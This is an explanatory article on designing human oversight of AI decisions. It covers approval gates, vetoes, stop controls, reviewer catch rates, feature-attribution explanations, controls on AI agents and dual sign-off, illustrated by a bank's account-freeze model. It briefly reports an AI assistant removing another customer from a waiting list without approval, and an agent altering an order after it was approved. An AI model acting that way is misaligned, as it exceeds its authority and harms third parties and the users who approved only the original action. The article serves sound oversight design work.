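# Human oversight of AI decisions: review, veto, dual sign-off and feature-attribution explanations

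## What it means for a person to oversee an AI decision

Human oversight of AI means that an organisation assigns people to monitor what an AI system produces and to step in when an output is wrong or harmful. Hospitals do this with software that reads scans, and welfare offices do it with software that sorts claimants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which the person intervenes where judgement, fixed criteria or the law call for it, and which is effective to the extent that harms become rarer and less severe. This person is usually called the "human in the loop", a term that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to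 train the model. A bank employee who signs off a high-impact action, meaning one that can seriously harm someone or is hard to reverse, has a role close to the aviation and weapons roles combined.

### From a score to a frozen account

Suppose a bank uses a model to find accounts that thieves have taken over. The model takes in an account's recent activity and outputs a score between 0 and 1, say 0.93. Managers at the bank have chosen a threshold, say 0.90, and software recommends freezing any account that scores above it. A human reviewer then approves the freeze, rejects it or asks for more information. If the reviewer approves, the bank blocks the customer's cards and payments.

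Whoever chose the threshold has already made a good part of the decision. A lower threshold finds more theft but also flags more innocent customers. The threshold also determines which cases the reviewer sees, since thefts that score below 0.90 never reach the queue.

In an ordinary week the model proposes 1,000 freezes, of which 50 are wrong. A wrong freeze may make someone's rent payment bounce. A single reviewer working 40 hours has 2.4 minutes for each proposal and sees a wrong one about every 48 minutes.

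### When the person acts

The bank can use an approval gate, which requires a person to approve each freeze before it takes effect. Reviewers could then, in principle, prevent all 50 wrong freezes. But approval takes time, and a thief who controls an account can keep emptying it while the bank waits for approval.

Alternatively, each freeze goes ahead after two hours unless a reviewer objects, which gives the reviewer a veto. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scale of automation puts approval and veto at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that they differ in kind, with an approval requirement acting as a gate and a veto window as a switch. If the reviewer is ill, an approval requirement blocks every freeze and the thefts continue, while a veto window lets every freeze through, including the wrong ones.

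Under monitoring with a stop control, freezes take effect at once while a person watches the stream of decisions and can halt the system in a safe state. This suits failures that come in bulk. If a large employer changes its payroll provider and the model starts flagging 400 people's wages, the person at the dashboard can see the spike and stop the run, although somebody still has to release the accounts the bank has already frozen. The 50 wrong freezes in an ordinary week don't produce a spike for that person to notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that monitoring needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

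Review on appeal begins after the harm. A customer complains, someone reviews the file, and the bank lifts the freeze and perhaps pays compensation. The bank can also use upheld appeals to decide where to retrain the model or move the threshold, which helps later customers. An appeal can shorten the complaining customer's freeze but cannot prevent it, and only people who know they can appeal and take the trouble get a review. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) therefore treats the time before an output takes effect as the critical window.

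A bank can combine these, for instance with a veto window for most accounts and an approval gate where a freeze would stop a company's payroll. But as Baum and Laux point out, a person who clicks "approve" on everything is not an overseer just because their approval is required before the decision takes effect.

### Catching errors and blocking good decisions

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer blocks. A reviewer who blocks 30 of the 50 wrong freezes has a catch rate of 60 per cent. A false veto is a correct proposal that the reviewer blocks. For example, a thief has taken over an account, but the reviewer rejects the freeze because the customer's history looks respectable. Both terms have older equivalents in signal detection theory, the part of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum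 and Schlicker, 2024) applies that theory to human overseers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests language models as overseers and reports a "hit rate" for errors rejected and a "false-alarm rate" for correct recommendations rejected.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. If a reviewer can only approve or veto a freeze, approving a wrong one is overreliance and vetoing a correct one is underreliance.

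Automation bias is a tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking. For example, a bank reviewer sees the model's score of 0.97, approves the account freeze, and never opens the note in which the customer told the bank about a house purchase. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, separate errors of commission like this one, where a person acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. A clerk makes an error of omission if they hear a customer report strange payments and do nothing because the model has not flagged the account. Overreliance can also happen without bias, because even a careful reviewer will approve a wrong freeze if nothing in the file shows that it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the related problem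 of complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a reviewer handles many requests. For example, a reviewer might read the account notes on Monday but only glance at the score by the 900th proposal on Friday. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same decline among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which then asked by default for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, now the default on several of its plans, and acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

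An approval rate alone doesn't show whether anyone is checking the AI's decisions. In the bank, 97 per cent approval means that reviewers block 30 freezes a week. Those could all be among the 50 wrong freezes, which would be a catch rate of 60 per cent, or they could all be correct freezes, which would be a catch rate of zero. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point more generally in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, where they say that agreement with the AI does not show whether people can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

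### Two tests that come apart

People often justify having a human reviewer by saying that the person and the model together do better than the model alone. That is a separate question from whether the reviewer catches errors, and four imaginary reviewers show how much the two answers can differ.

| Reviewer | Wrong freezes blocked (of 50) | Correct freezes blocked (of 950) | Wrong outcomes left | Decisions right |
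| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Sparing | 5 | 0 | 45 | 95.5% |
| Selective | 30 | 19 | 39 | 96.1% |
| Suspicious | 42 | 95 | 103 | 89.7% |

The sparing reviewer produces fewer wrong outcomes than the model alone but still lets 45 of the 50 wrong freezes through. The suspicious reviewer has the highest catch rate in the table, 84 per cent, but more than doubles the number of wrong outcomes. Because correct proposals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, a reviewer reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if the false-veto rate is below one nineteenth of the catch rate. Even a reviewer who caught every wrong freeze would increase that number by blocking more than 50 of the 950 correct ones.

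The selective and suspicious reviewers are about equally good at telling correct freezes from mistaken ones. Signal detection theory measures that ability by *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-veto rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. For both reviewers, *d′* is about 2.3. They differ in how much evidence they want before they block a freeze. If the bank only urges its staff to be more sceptical, it should expect catches and false vetoes to rise together.

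Counting a wrong freeze and a missed theft as equally bad is a choice. If the bank considers a wrong freeze more than about 2.3 times as bad as failing to stop a theft, the suspicious reviewer is better than no reviewer. If it considers a wrong freeze more than about 6.3 times as bad, the suspicious reviewer is also better than the selective one.

Gaube and colleagues treat error detection and "synergy" as separate goals. Synergy is more demanding because the person must correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that the pair outperforms either the person or the model alone. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this complementary performance, and they warn about a weaker test that is easy to pass, in which the pair only has to outperform the person alone. An analyst who would get 85 per cent of the accounts right alone can reach 95 per cent without checking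 anything, by always agreeing with a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that a person in the reviewer's position is likely to do badly, using process plants and some examples from flight decks. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves them the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, making it swing back and forth around the target instead of moving it smoothly to a new level. Operators' knowledge of the process suffers too, since people recall best what they use often and learn it by seeing the results of their own actions. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated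 plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would not have them.

Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person monitoring a system cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also unclear by what standard operators should judge the computer's decisions, since the plant installed it because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge called monitoring those decisions "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

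The bank fits this pattern fairly well. Its analysts once investigated accounts from scratch and learned from how the cases turned out, but now they see only accounts the model has scored above 0.90. As the model improves, the wrong freezes that remain should be the ones that look most like theft. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports something similar for face recognition. At the strictest setting, with one false match per 100,000 comparisons of different people, reviewers caught the software's false matches less than half as often as at looser settings. This is evidence about the effect of harder cases, not of lost practice. Customers may still be better off when the catch rate falls. If a stricter threshold cut the wrong freezes from 50 to 10 and the catch rate from 60 to 30 per cent, 7 would get through instead of 20, though the reviewer would contribute much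 less, catching 3 instead of 30.

Parts of Bainbridge's argument carry over less easily. Her operator may have only seconds to act, whereas a bank reviewer has minutes and can make phone calls, and she accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The puzzle about standards remains in the AI literature. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) records the objection that organisations adopt many AI systems precisely to outdo human experts. The objection is much weaker when the reviewer can learn something that the model lacks, for example by phoning the customer, but it still applies when the reviewer only rereads the model's inputs.

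### Why organisations add explanations

Many organisations try to help by showing the reviewer a post-hoc explanation of the model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. SHAP, a family of such methods, divides the shares using a rule from cooperative game theory. For the account that scored 0.93, the reviewer might see a bar chart with a long bar for a first payment to an overseas payee and a shorter one for a login at night. Unlike the score alone, the chart lets a reviewer who knows that the customer is buying a house abroad see that the score rests largely on that payment, and block the freeze. One worry is that the chart may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model actually computes, since SHAP and similar methods only approximate it. Fok and Weld think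 faithfulness matters much less than whether the explanation lets the reviewer verify that the recommendation is correct, and a chart of influential inputs typically does not.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Analysing a design can show what a reviewer is able to stop, and reading the law can show what an organisation owes the people affected, but neither shows how often reviewers use their powers. A mathematical proof can rule out some property for every model and attribution method that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't involve reviewers. Tests on models are narrower than proofs. Researchers alter a model, or build one whose workings they know, and check whether the explanation matches how the model works.

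Controlled experiments with people are the most direct way to measure catch rates and false vetoes, because the experimenters know which recommendations are wrong. If they also assign explanations at random, they can attribute a difference in performance to the explanation. It is harder to say whether the results hold for professionals, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

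Records and case reports from deployed systems involve real reviewers and real consequences, but they usually lack the total number of wrong decisions, which the bank example set at 50. A real bank can count the freezes its reviewers blocked, but it learns about the wrong freezes they approved only when a customer complains or somebody rechecks a sample.

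## How approval, veto and stop powers are designed

A reviewer can stop only the actions that the system is designed to let them stop. Before a bank assigns anyone to check account freezes, it has to decide which freezes need a person's approval, which software holds them until then, what the reviewer sees, how long an approval stays valid and what happens if nobody responds. The same choices are harder to make for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, because a single agent can take many kinds of action.

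### Which actions wait for a person

The usual criteria for requiring approval are how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need a person's approval. The guide accepts approval by several other agents for moderate-stakes actions, but calls for a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, adds unusual behaviour as a criterion, such as picking a delivery route twice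 as long as the median. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain amount.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on whose position is considered. The bank can lift an account freeze in a minute, so the freeze looks reversible in its database, but a customer whose rent payment bounced may still owe a late fee.

Approving a task doesn't settle what an agent may do to complete it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that reserved gym classes in Australia further ahead than the booking system permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change. Few people would classify that removal as a high-impact action, but a rule requiring approval for any change to another customer's records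 would have covered it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

### Where to enforce the gate

The simplest approval gate is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "ask before you freeze an account". It works only if the model follows it. IMDA recommends building fixed rules into the tools instead, especially for riskier actions. In the bank, the account system would reject any freeze request without a valid approval. If the model sent one anyway, it would get an error message and the customer's cards would keep working.

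A gate like this covers only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also has a password that lets it edit account records directly, it can mark an account as frozen without sending a freeze request. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore combines approval with narrow permissions, and advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, together with banks and financial technology companies, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposed framework built around such a checkpoint. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the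 steps. The software first verifies the agent against a register. It then retrieves the rules for the proposed action, which may come from regulation, the firm's own policies or the customer's mandate. A "disposition engine" compares the action with those rules and denies, escalates, executes or observes it, and a log records the result. According to Fintech News Singapore, observing means that the action goes ahead but the software flags it for monitoring.

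Our bank could use all four outcomes, none of which is a veto window. It might execute freezes on ordinary personal accounts automatically, observe them for a month after each model update, escalate any freeze on a company's payroll account, and deny any freeze proposed by an agent registered only to answer customers' questions.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways of installing the checkpoint. Developers can build it into the agent, which then produces a record before each action, or the firm can use a gateway to intercept existing agents' calls to other systems. The built-in version relies on developers covering every kind of action. A gateway doesn't need their cooperation, but it misses anything the agent can do without an outside call.

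### What the reviewer sees

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, because people struggle to decipher long logs, and adding the action's risk or a confidence score. In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, behavioural scientist Tsipursky asks for more specifics: the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the records affected, the money at stake and the consequences of going ahead.

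A short explanation in an approval request can leave out an important risk, as one of IMDA's own case studies shows. CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, adds a plain-language explanation when it asks a user to approve a complicated command. In the example, the command makes a compressed backup of a database, and the explanation describes the operation as read-only. That is true of the database, but the command also writes a file whose name contains only the date, so it would overwrite a backup made earlier the same day. If the user then mistyped the database password, the command would probably replace a good backup with an empty one. A user who read only the explanation would have no reason to suspect this, so the request should also show the exact command, and someone who can read it should approve it.

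### What a yes covers, and for how long

Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the delivery address, so the order is no longer the one the employee approved. Tsipursky argues that the system should cancel an approval and ask for a new one when the supplier, destination, value or payment details change materially.

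A system can use a hash to check that the action it is about to take is the one the reviewer approved. A hash is a short string that a program computes from the details of an action, and it changes if any detail changes. The approval software stores the hash of what the reviewer saw. Just before acting, the executing system computes the hash of what it is about to do, and refuses if the two differ. Each approval should also work only once, so that an agent can't use it to make the same payment twice.

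IBM sells a version of this with two security companies, Yubico and Auth0. A policy engine lets routine actions through and sends each risky one to an authorised person as a separate request, for example to approve a transfer of $500,000 to a named vendor. The person approves it by touching a hardware key. This is good evidence that a particular person approved a particular transfer, but it doesn't show that they checked the invoice.

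An approval also needs an expiry time, because the facts can change before the action is carried out. Suppose a reviewer approves a freeze at 10:00, a fault delays it, and at 10:20 the customer phones to explain the payment. If the freeze goes through at 10:30, it will match what the reviewer approved but will be wrong. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example of a limit, and the Australian Signals Directorate asks for expiry timers when one agent hands its authority to another.

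If each approval covers only one exact action, people get many more requests, and approval fatigue returns. CodeBuddy therefore uses broader approvals for some actions. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for a project or a command. The protection then depends as much on a monitor that Tencent adds as on the person. The monitor requests approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, such as a command for fetching documentation that now also writes an unexpected file.

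Another compromise is to have a person approve limits in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company in IMDA's collection, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a buffer. Special hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The cap prevents very large mistaken transfers, but it won't block an overpayment to one employee that is smaller than the buffer.

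### What happens when nobody answers

If a reviewer doesn't respond, the action is blocked under an approval gate but goes ahead under a veto system. How much this matters depends on how often reviewers fail to respond. A veto stops a mistake only if the reviewer opens the case, notices the mistake and acts on it. If reviewers open half of the cases, notice the mistake in 60 per cent of the wrong ones they open, and act on 90 per cent of the mistakes they notice, the veto stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27 per cent of mistakes.

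In the bank's ordinary week, with 50 wrong freezes and 950 correct ones, the same reviewer gets quite different results under the two designs. The table assumes the reviewer never blocks a correct freeze after opening it.

| Design | Wrong freezes that take effect | Correct freezes that never take effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto, half the cases opened | 36.5 | 0 |
| Approval gate, half the cases opened | 11.5 | 475 |
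| Approval gate, every case opened | 23 | 0 |

When the reviewer opens only half the cases, the approval gate stops the most wrong freezes, but mainly because many are never reviewed. The same backlog also lets 475 thieves avoid a freeze. If managers require the reviewer to clear the queue, the gate blocks 54 per cent of the wrong freezes, twice as many as the veto. This optimistically assumes that the reviewer notices as much when handling twice as many cases.

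In a related setting, Singapore's banks release held transfers if the customer doesn't respond. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025), seven large banks may hold or reject transfers that rapidly drain a personal account with a balance of $50,000 or more. The bank notifies the customer through its app or website, and a held transfer goes through automatically after 24 hours. The association says that a threshold below $50,000 could cause too many false alerts. If most held transfers are genuine, releasing them automatically spares most customers any effort. But the hold does little for a fraud victim who doesn't see the notice in time, unless the bank intervenes on its own.

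IMDA recommends the opposite default for agents, which is to deny an action if the people who approve it are unreachable or the organisation has no approval policy for it.

Neither default suits account freezes very well, since refusing the freeze helps a thief and letting it go ahead harms an innocent customer. When no reviewer responds, the bank could take a milder action, such as blocking payments to new recipients while still allowing card and rent payments. This would leave less damage for a late reviewer to repair, whether or not the suspicion was correct.

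### The authority to refuse, and the log

A veto is of little use if reviewers get into trouble for using it. If managers blame a reviewer for every theft that follows a veto, but nobody for the wrong freezes the reviewer approved, approving is the safe choice. Paperwork can have the same effect, because a bank that asked for reasons only when people reject would make approving quicker. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking for a written reason before the person approves or rejects. Tsipursky would also let the reviewer ask a question or pass the case to someone with different authority, which helps when the reviewer has doubts but can't yet justify a refusal. Some organisations require a second approver.

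IMDA suggests monitoring the reviewers too. It treats a low rejection rate or very quick responses as possible signs of rubber-stamping, and it proposes using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions deviate from the norm. That analysis could flag the reviewer who is catching the most errors. Suppose 5 per cent of freezes are wrong, and nine reviewers each block 1 per cent of freezes while a tenth blocks 7 per cent. Each of the nine can be catching at most a fifth of the wrong freezes in their queue. The analysis would flag the tenth, the only reviewer who could be catching most of the wrong freezes in their queue. Managers would need to recheck a sample of that person's vetoes before drawing any conclusion.

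For such rechecks, the log must contain more than "approved" or "rejected". Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that the system record both the action it proposed or took and the one the responsible person finally carried out. Tsipursky adds the agent's identity, the limits of its authority and the version of the request the reviewer saw on screen. Without that version, nobody can tell in a dispute whether the reviewer ignored a warning or never saw one. The Australian Signals Directorate advises denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any deletion of log records. To work out a catch rate, the bank must also record which freezes later turned out to be wrong.

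### When stopping does harm

Stopping a system midway through a task can leave things worse than letting it finish. If an agent is moving money between two accounts and someone halts it after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the money is in neither account. An agent interrupted while replacing a company's passwords one by one may lock half the staff out. One of the example systems in AESIA's guide is a smart insulin pump, and a patient whose pump switches off may be in as much danger as one who gets a wrong dose.

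Within a single database, engineers can group steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole. This doesn't work for an email or a payment to another bank, which can't be called back. For these, the designer can mark points at which nothing is half done and have the stop take effect at the next one. But a delayed stop gives a malfunctioning agent more time to do damage, so it makes sense to have an immediate stop as well, for cases where that damage would be worse than an unfinished job. For the pump, stopping could mean returning to the last schedule the doctor approved.

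AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a way to deactivate it immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the system's work. In the bank, switching off the model stops correct freezes as well as wrong ones, so the plan has to specify who looks for thefts in the meantime and who releases the accounts already frozen.

### When review pays

AESIA says that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate each action, even when there are many. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. A simple comparison of expected costs helps show when each position is right.

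Let *e* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *c* the catch rate and *L* the loss from a wrong action. Reviewing a proposal then saves *e·c·L* on average. Let *k* be the cost of one review, *f* the false-veto rate and *B* the loss from blocking a correct action. Review pays when

*e·c·L* > *k* + (1 − *e*)·*f·B*

Suppose 5 per cent of the bank's freezes are wrong, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of those, and each wrong freeze costs £400, including the customer's losses. A review costs £5, the reviewer blocks 4 per cent of correct freezes, and each of those false vetoes costs £100. On average, reviewing a proposal saves 0.05 × 0.6 × £400 = £12 and costs £5 + 0.95 × 0.04 × £100 = £8.80. Over 1,000 proposals, review leaves the bank £3,200 better off.

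If reviewers catch only 20 per cent of errors, the saving falls to £4 while the cost stays at £8.80, so the bank loses £4,800 a week by having people check. The break-even catch rate is 44 per cent, but it is far lower for more harmful actions. If a wrong action cost £40,000 and the other figures stayed the same, even a reviewer who caught 1 per cent of the errors would save the bank more than the review cost.

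The bank can't use this rule without an estimate of *c*. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment so that the organisation can see who spots them. People who know they are in a test may well check more carefully than they do in normal work, so the result is probably too high.

The cost *k* is also easy to underestimate. It includes the reviewer's wages and, under an approval gate, the money that thieves take while correct freezes wait for approval. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Wei You Pan, who wrote it, is an executive at MongoDB, a database company that sells software for such systems.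 He wants human judgement only "where it changes the outcome", but accepts that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability when people rarely intervene. The inequality leaves out audit and accountability. It also treats *c* as fixed, but a bank should expect *c* to fall if it sends more cases to the same reviewer.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Because review helps most where errors are common, an organisation can use selective review, in which the model acts alone when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to a person. The simplest version uses a cut-off on the model's confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that the best cut-off also depends on the person, who may do worse than the model on a hard case. They trained models to take the human decision-maker's accuracy into account, which they called learning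 to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "ask the person" as one more answer the model can give. When all errors are equally serious and asking the person has no drawback, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right on that case. To learn this rule, the model needs examples of what people decided on similar cases.

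Suppose the bank automatically freezes 600 accounts a week in confident cases, 12 of them wrongly, and sends 400 uncertain cases, 38 of them wrong, to its reviewer. With the costs above and a catch rate of 60 per cent, each review of an uncertain case saves £22.80 and costs £8.62. Reviewing a confident case would save £4.80 and cost £8.92. The bank therefore gains about £5,700 a week by reviewing only the uncertain cases, compared with £3,200 by reviewing all 1,000. But the reviewer catches about 23 of the 50 wrong freezes instead of 30. The reviewer also has 6 minutes for each case instead of 2.4, and if the extra time raised the catch rate to 79 per cent, the reviewer would again catch 30.

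The 12 customers in the confident group have no such chance, because confident errors never reach a reviewer. There may also be many more than 12 of these errors, because a model's confidence reflects the data it learned from, and when something new happens it can be confidently wrong about a whole group at once. If the model gave very high scores to the 400 employees whose payroll provider changed, all 400 freezes would go ahead without review. Selective review also fits awkwardly with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice that the agent shouldn't decide when it needs approval, because the model produces the score, even though designers set the cut-off. Designers can limit the problem by requiring approval for the most harmful actions whatever the score.

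The bank can also send the reviewer a random sample of the confident cases. A 2 per cent sample of 600 freezes is 12 cases a week. If 2 per cent of those are wrong, the sample would contain a wrong freeze about once a month, which is too infrequent to measure an ordinary error rate with any precision. In the week of the payroll change, though, the sample would include about eight people with the same employer, and a reviewer would almost certainly notice the pattern.

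## Dual sign-off and what a second person adds

Some organisations require dual sign-off for their most serious decisions, meaning that two authorised people must each approve an action before it goes ahead. This is also called dual control or the four-eyes principle. In the bank, freezing a large company's payroll account might need approval from both a fraud analyst and a manager. How much the second approval helps depends on which risk the bank is guarding against and how often the two people miss the same mistakes.

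### Where the rule comes from

The best-known version of dual sign-off controls the launch of nuclear weapons. The United States Air Force's "two-person concept" is meant to prevent one person from launching a weapon by accident or out of malice. In a Minuteman missile crew, both operators compare the code in a launch order with a sealed copy. The copy is kept in a safe with two locks, and each operator can open only one of them. Each operator then turns a launch key, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The operators judge only whether the order is genuine, not whether the launch is a good idea.

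Banks have long used a version of dual sign-off called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a payment and another releases it. An embezzler then needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague, and the checker may also notice a mistake such as an extra zero.

Double reading in medicine addresses the risk that an honest and competent specialist overlooks something. Two radiologists read the same mammogram (a breast X-ray) because an early tumour can be very hard to see, and European guidelines recommend this for screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

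Dual sign-off can require two people to act without requiring both to judge the decision. Two launch keys stop anyone from acting alone in secret, but they don't prevent a mistake that neither person examines. If the bank's manager signs whatever the analyst has signed, only the analyst has judged the request. A dishonest analyst might still hesitate to put a fraudulent request in front of a manager, but ordinary mistaken freezes would go through as before.

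### How much a second reviewer catches

Suppose either reviewer can veto, so a wrong freeze takes effect only if both miss it. If each reviewer misses a wrong freeze with probability *m*, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *m*².

In practice misses tend to coincide, and the correlation *r* measures how much. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same cases. A yes-or-no event with probability *m* has variance *m*(1 − *m*), so the covariance of the two misses is *r·m*(1 − *m*). The covariance is also the probability that both miss minus *m*², which gives

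P(both miss) = *m*² + *r·m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.4, one reviewer lets through 20 of the bank's 50 wrong freezes, and two independent reviewers let through 8. With *r* = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a wrong freeze is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28, so 14 get through. With *r* = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing new.

By the same formula, the second reviewer catches (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) of the mistakes the first missed. At *r* = 0.5 that is 30 per cent, half the rate the same person would achieve on an unreviewed queue.

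A second reviewer also increases false vetoes. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 4 per cent of the 950 correct freezes, one reviewer blocks 38 and two independent reviewers block about 74. Correlation lowers this number because the two often object to the same correct freezes. At *r* = 0.5, they block about 56.

With the costs used earlier (£400 for a wrong freeze, £100 for a blocked correct one and £5 for a review), a second reviewer costs more than they save on ordinary accounts. They need to check only the 932 freezes that the first reviewer approved, which costs £4,660. If the two are independent, the second stops 12 more wrong freezes, saving £4,800, but adds about £3,650 in false vetoes, leaving the bank about £3,500 a week worse off than with one reviewer. A second reviewer is worth the cost only if a wrong freeze costs more than about £690, or about £1,080 if *r* is 0.5 for both misses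 and false vetoes. Wrongly freezing a company's payroll could easily cost more than that, so it makes sense to keep dual sign-off for such actions.

### Why two people miss the same error

Some correlation arises even when reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose nothing in the file reveals 10 of the 50 wrong freezes, so everyone misses them, and each reviewer independently misses a quarter of the other 40. Each reviewer still misses 20 in total. Both miss the same 10 hidden ones and an average of 2.5 of the rest, so *r* is about 0.38. More reviewers can't bring the number missed by everyone below 10 unless someone gets new information, for example by phoning the customer.

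In breast screening, there is a similar limit to what a second reader can catch. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms found no visible sign of cancer in 82 of them, so a second reader could have helped with at most the other 37.

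A shared AI recommendation makes the two reviewers' judgments more correlated. If both see the score of 0.93 before they open the file, they start from the same suggestion. If they also see the same bar chart of influential inputs, they will probably look at the same payment, and both may skip the customer's note about a house purchase. Something similar can happen after a mistaken face-recognition match, when police ask a witness to confirm the person the software picked.

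Each signer may also rely on the other. A manager who sees that the analyst has approved a freeze may reasonably treat that as evidence, but it is weak evidence if the analyst was relying on the model. The analyst may read less carefully because the manager will check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this shifting of responsibility among nurses, and adds that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

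Reviewers' reliance on each other can cancel the benefit of adding a second person. If it makes each reviewer miss 55 per cent of wrong freezes instead of 40, and *r* is 0.5, the pair lets about 21 through, compared with 20 for one careful reviewer working alone.

An organisation can make the two people less likely to miss the same errors by giving them different tasks. If the analyst studies the payments while the manager phones the customer, each has a good chance of catching what the other can't see.

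### Blind or sequential review, and what to do about disagreement

In blind parallel review, two people decide the same case without seeing each other's decision. In sequential review, the second person sees what the first decided. Screening programmes use both designs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the German programme requires two independent radiologists. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment.

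Sequential review takes less time if one veto is final, because the second person can skip every case the first has blocked. The second person can also concentrate on whatever worried the first. Blind review prevents the first opinion from influencing the second, and it lets the organisation measure *r*. Suppose the bank plants 100 wrong freezes in the queue. If each reviewer misses 40 of them and 28 are missed by both, then *r* is 0.5. An easy compromise is to hold the reviews in sequence but hide the first decision until the second person has recorded their own.

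When two reviewers disagree, somebody has to decide what happens. The table shows the bank's ordinary week under several rules, assuming independent reviewers who each miss 40 per cent of wrong freezes and wrongly block 4 per cent of correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong freezes let through (of 50) | Correct freezes blocked (of 950) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20 | 38 |
| Two reviewers, either can veto | 8 | 74 |
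| Two reviewers, both must veto | 32 | 2 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 18 | 4 |

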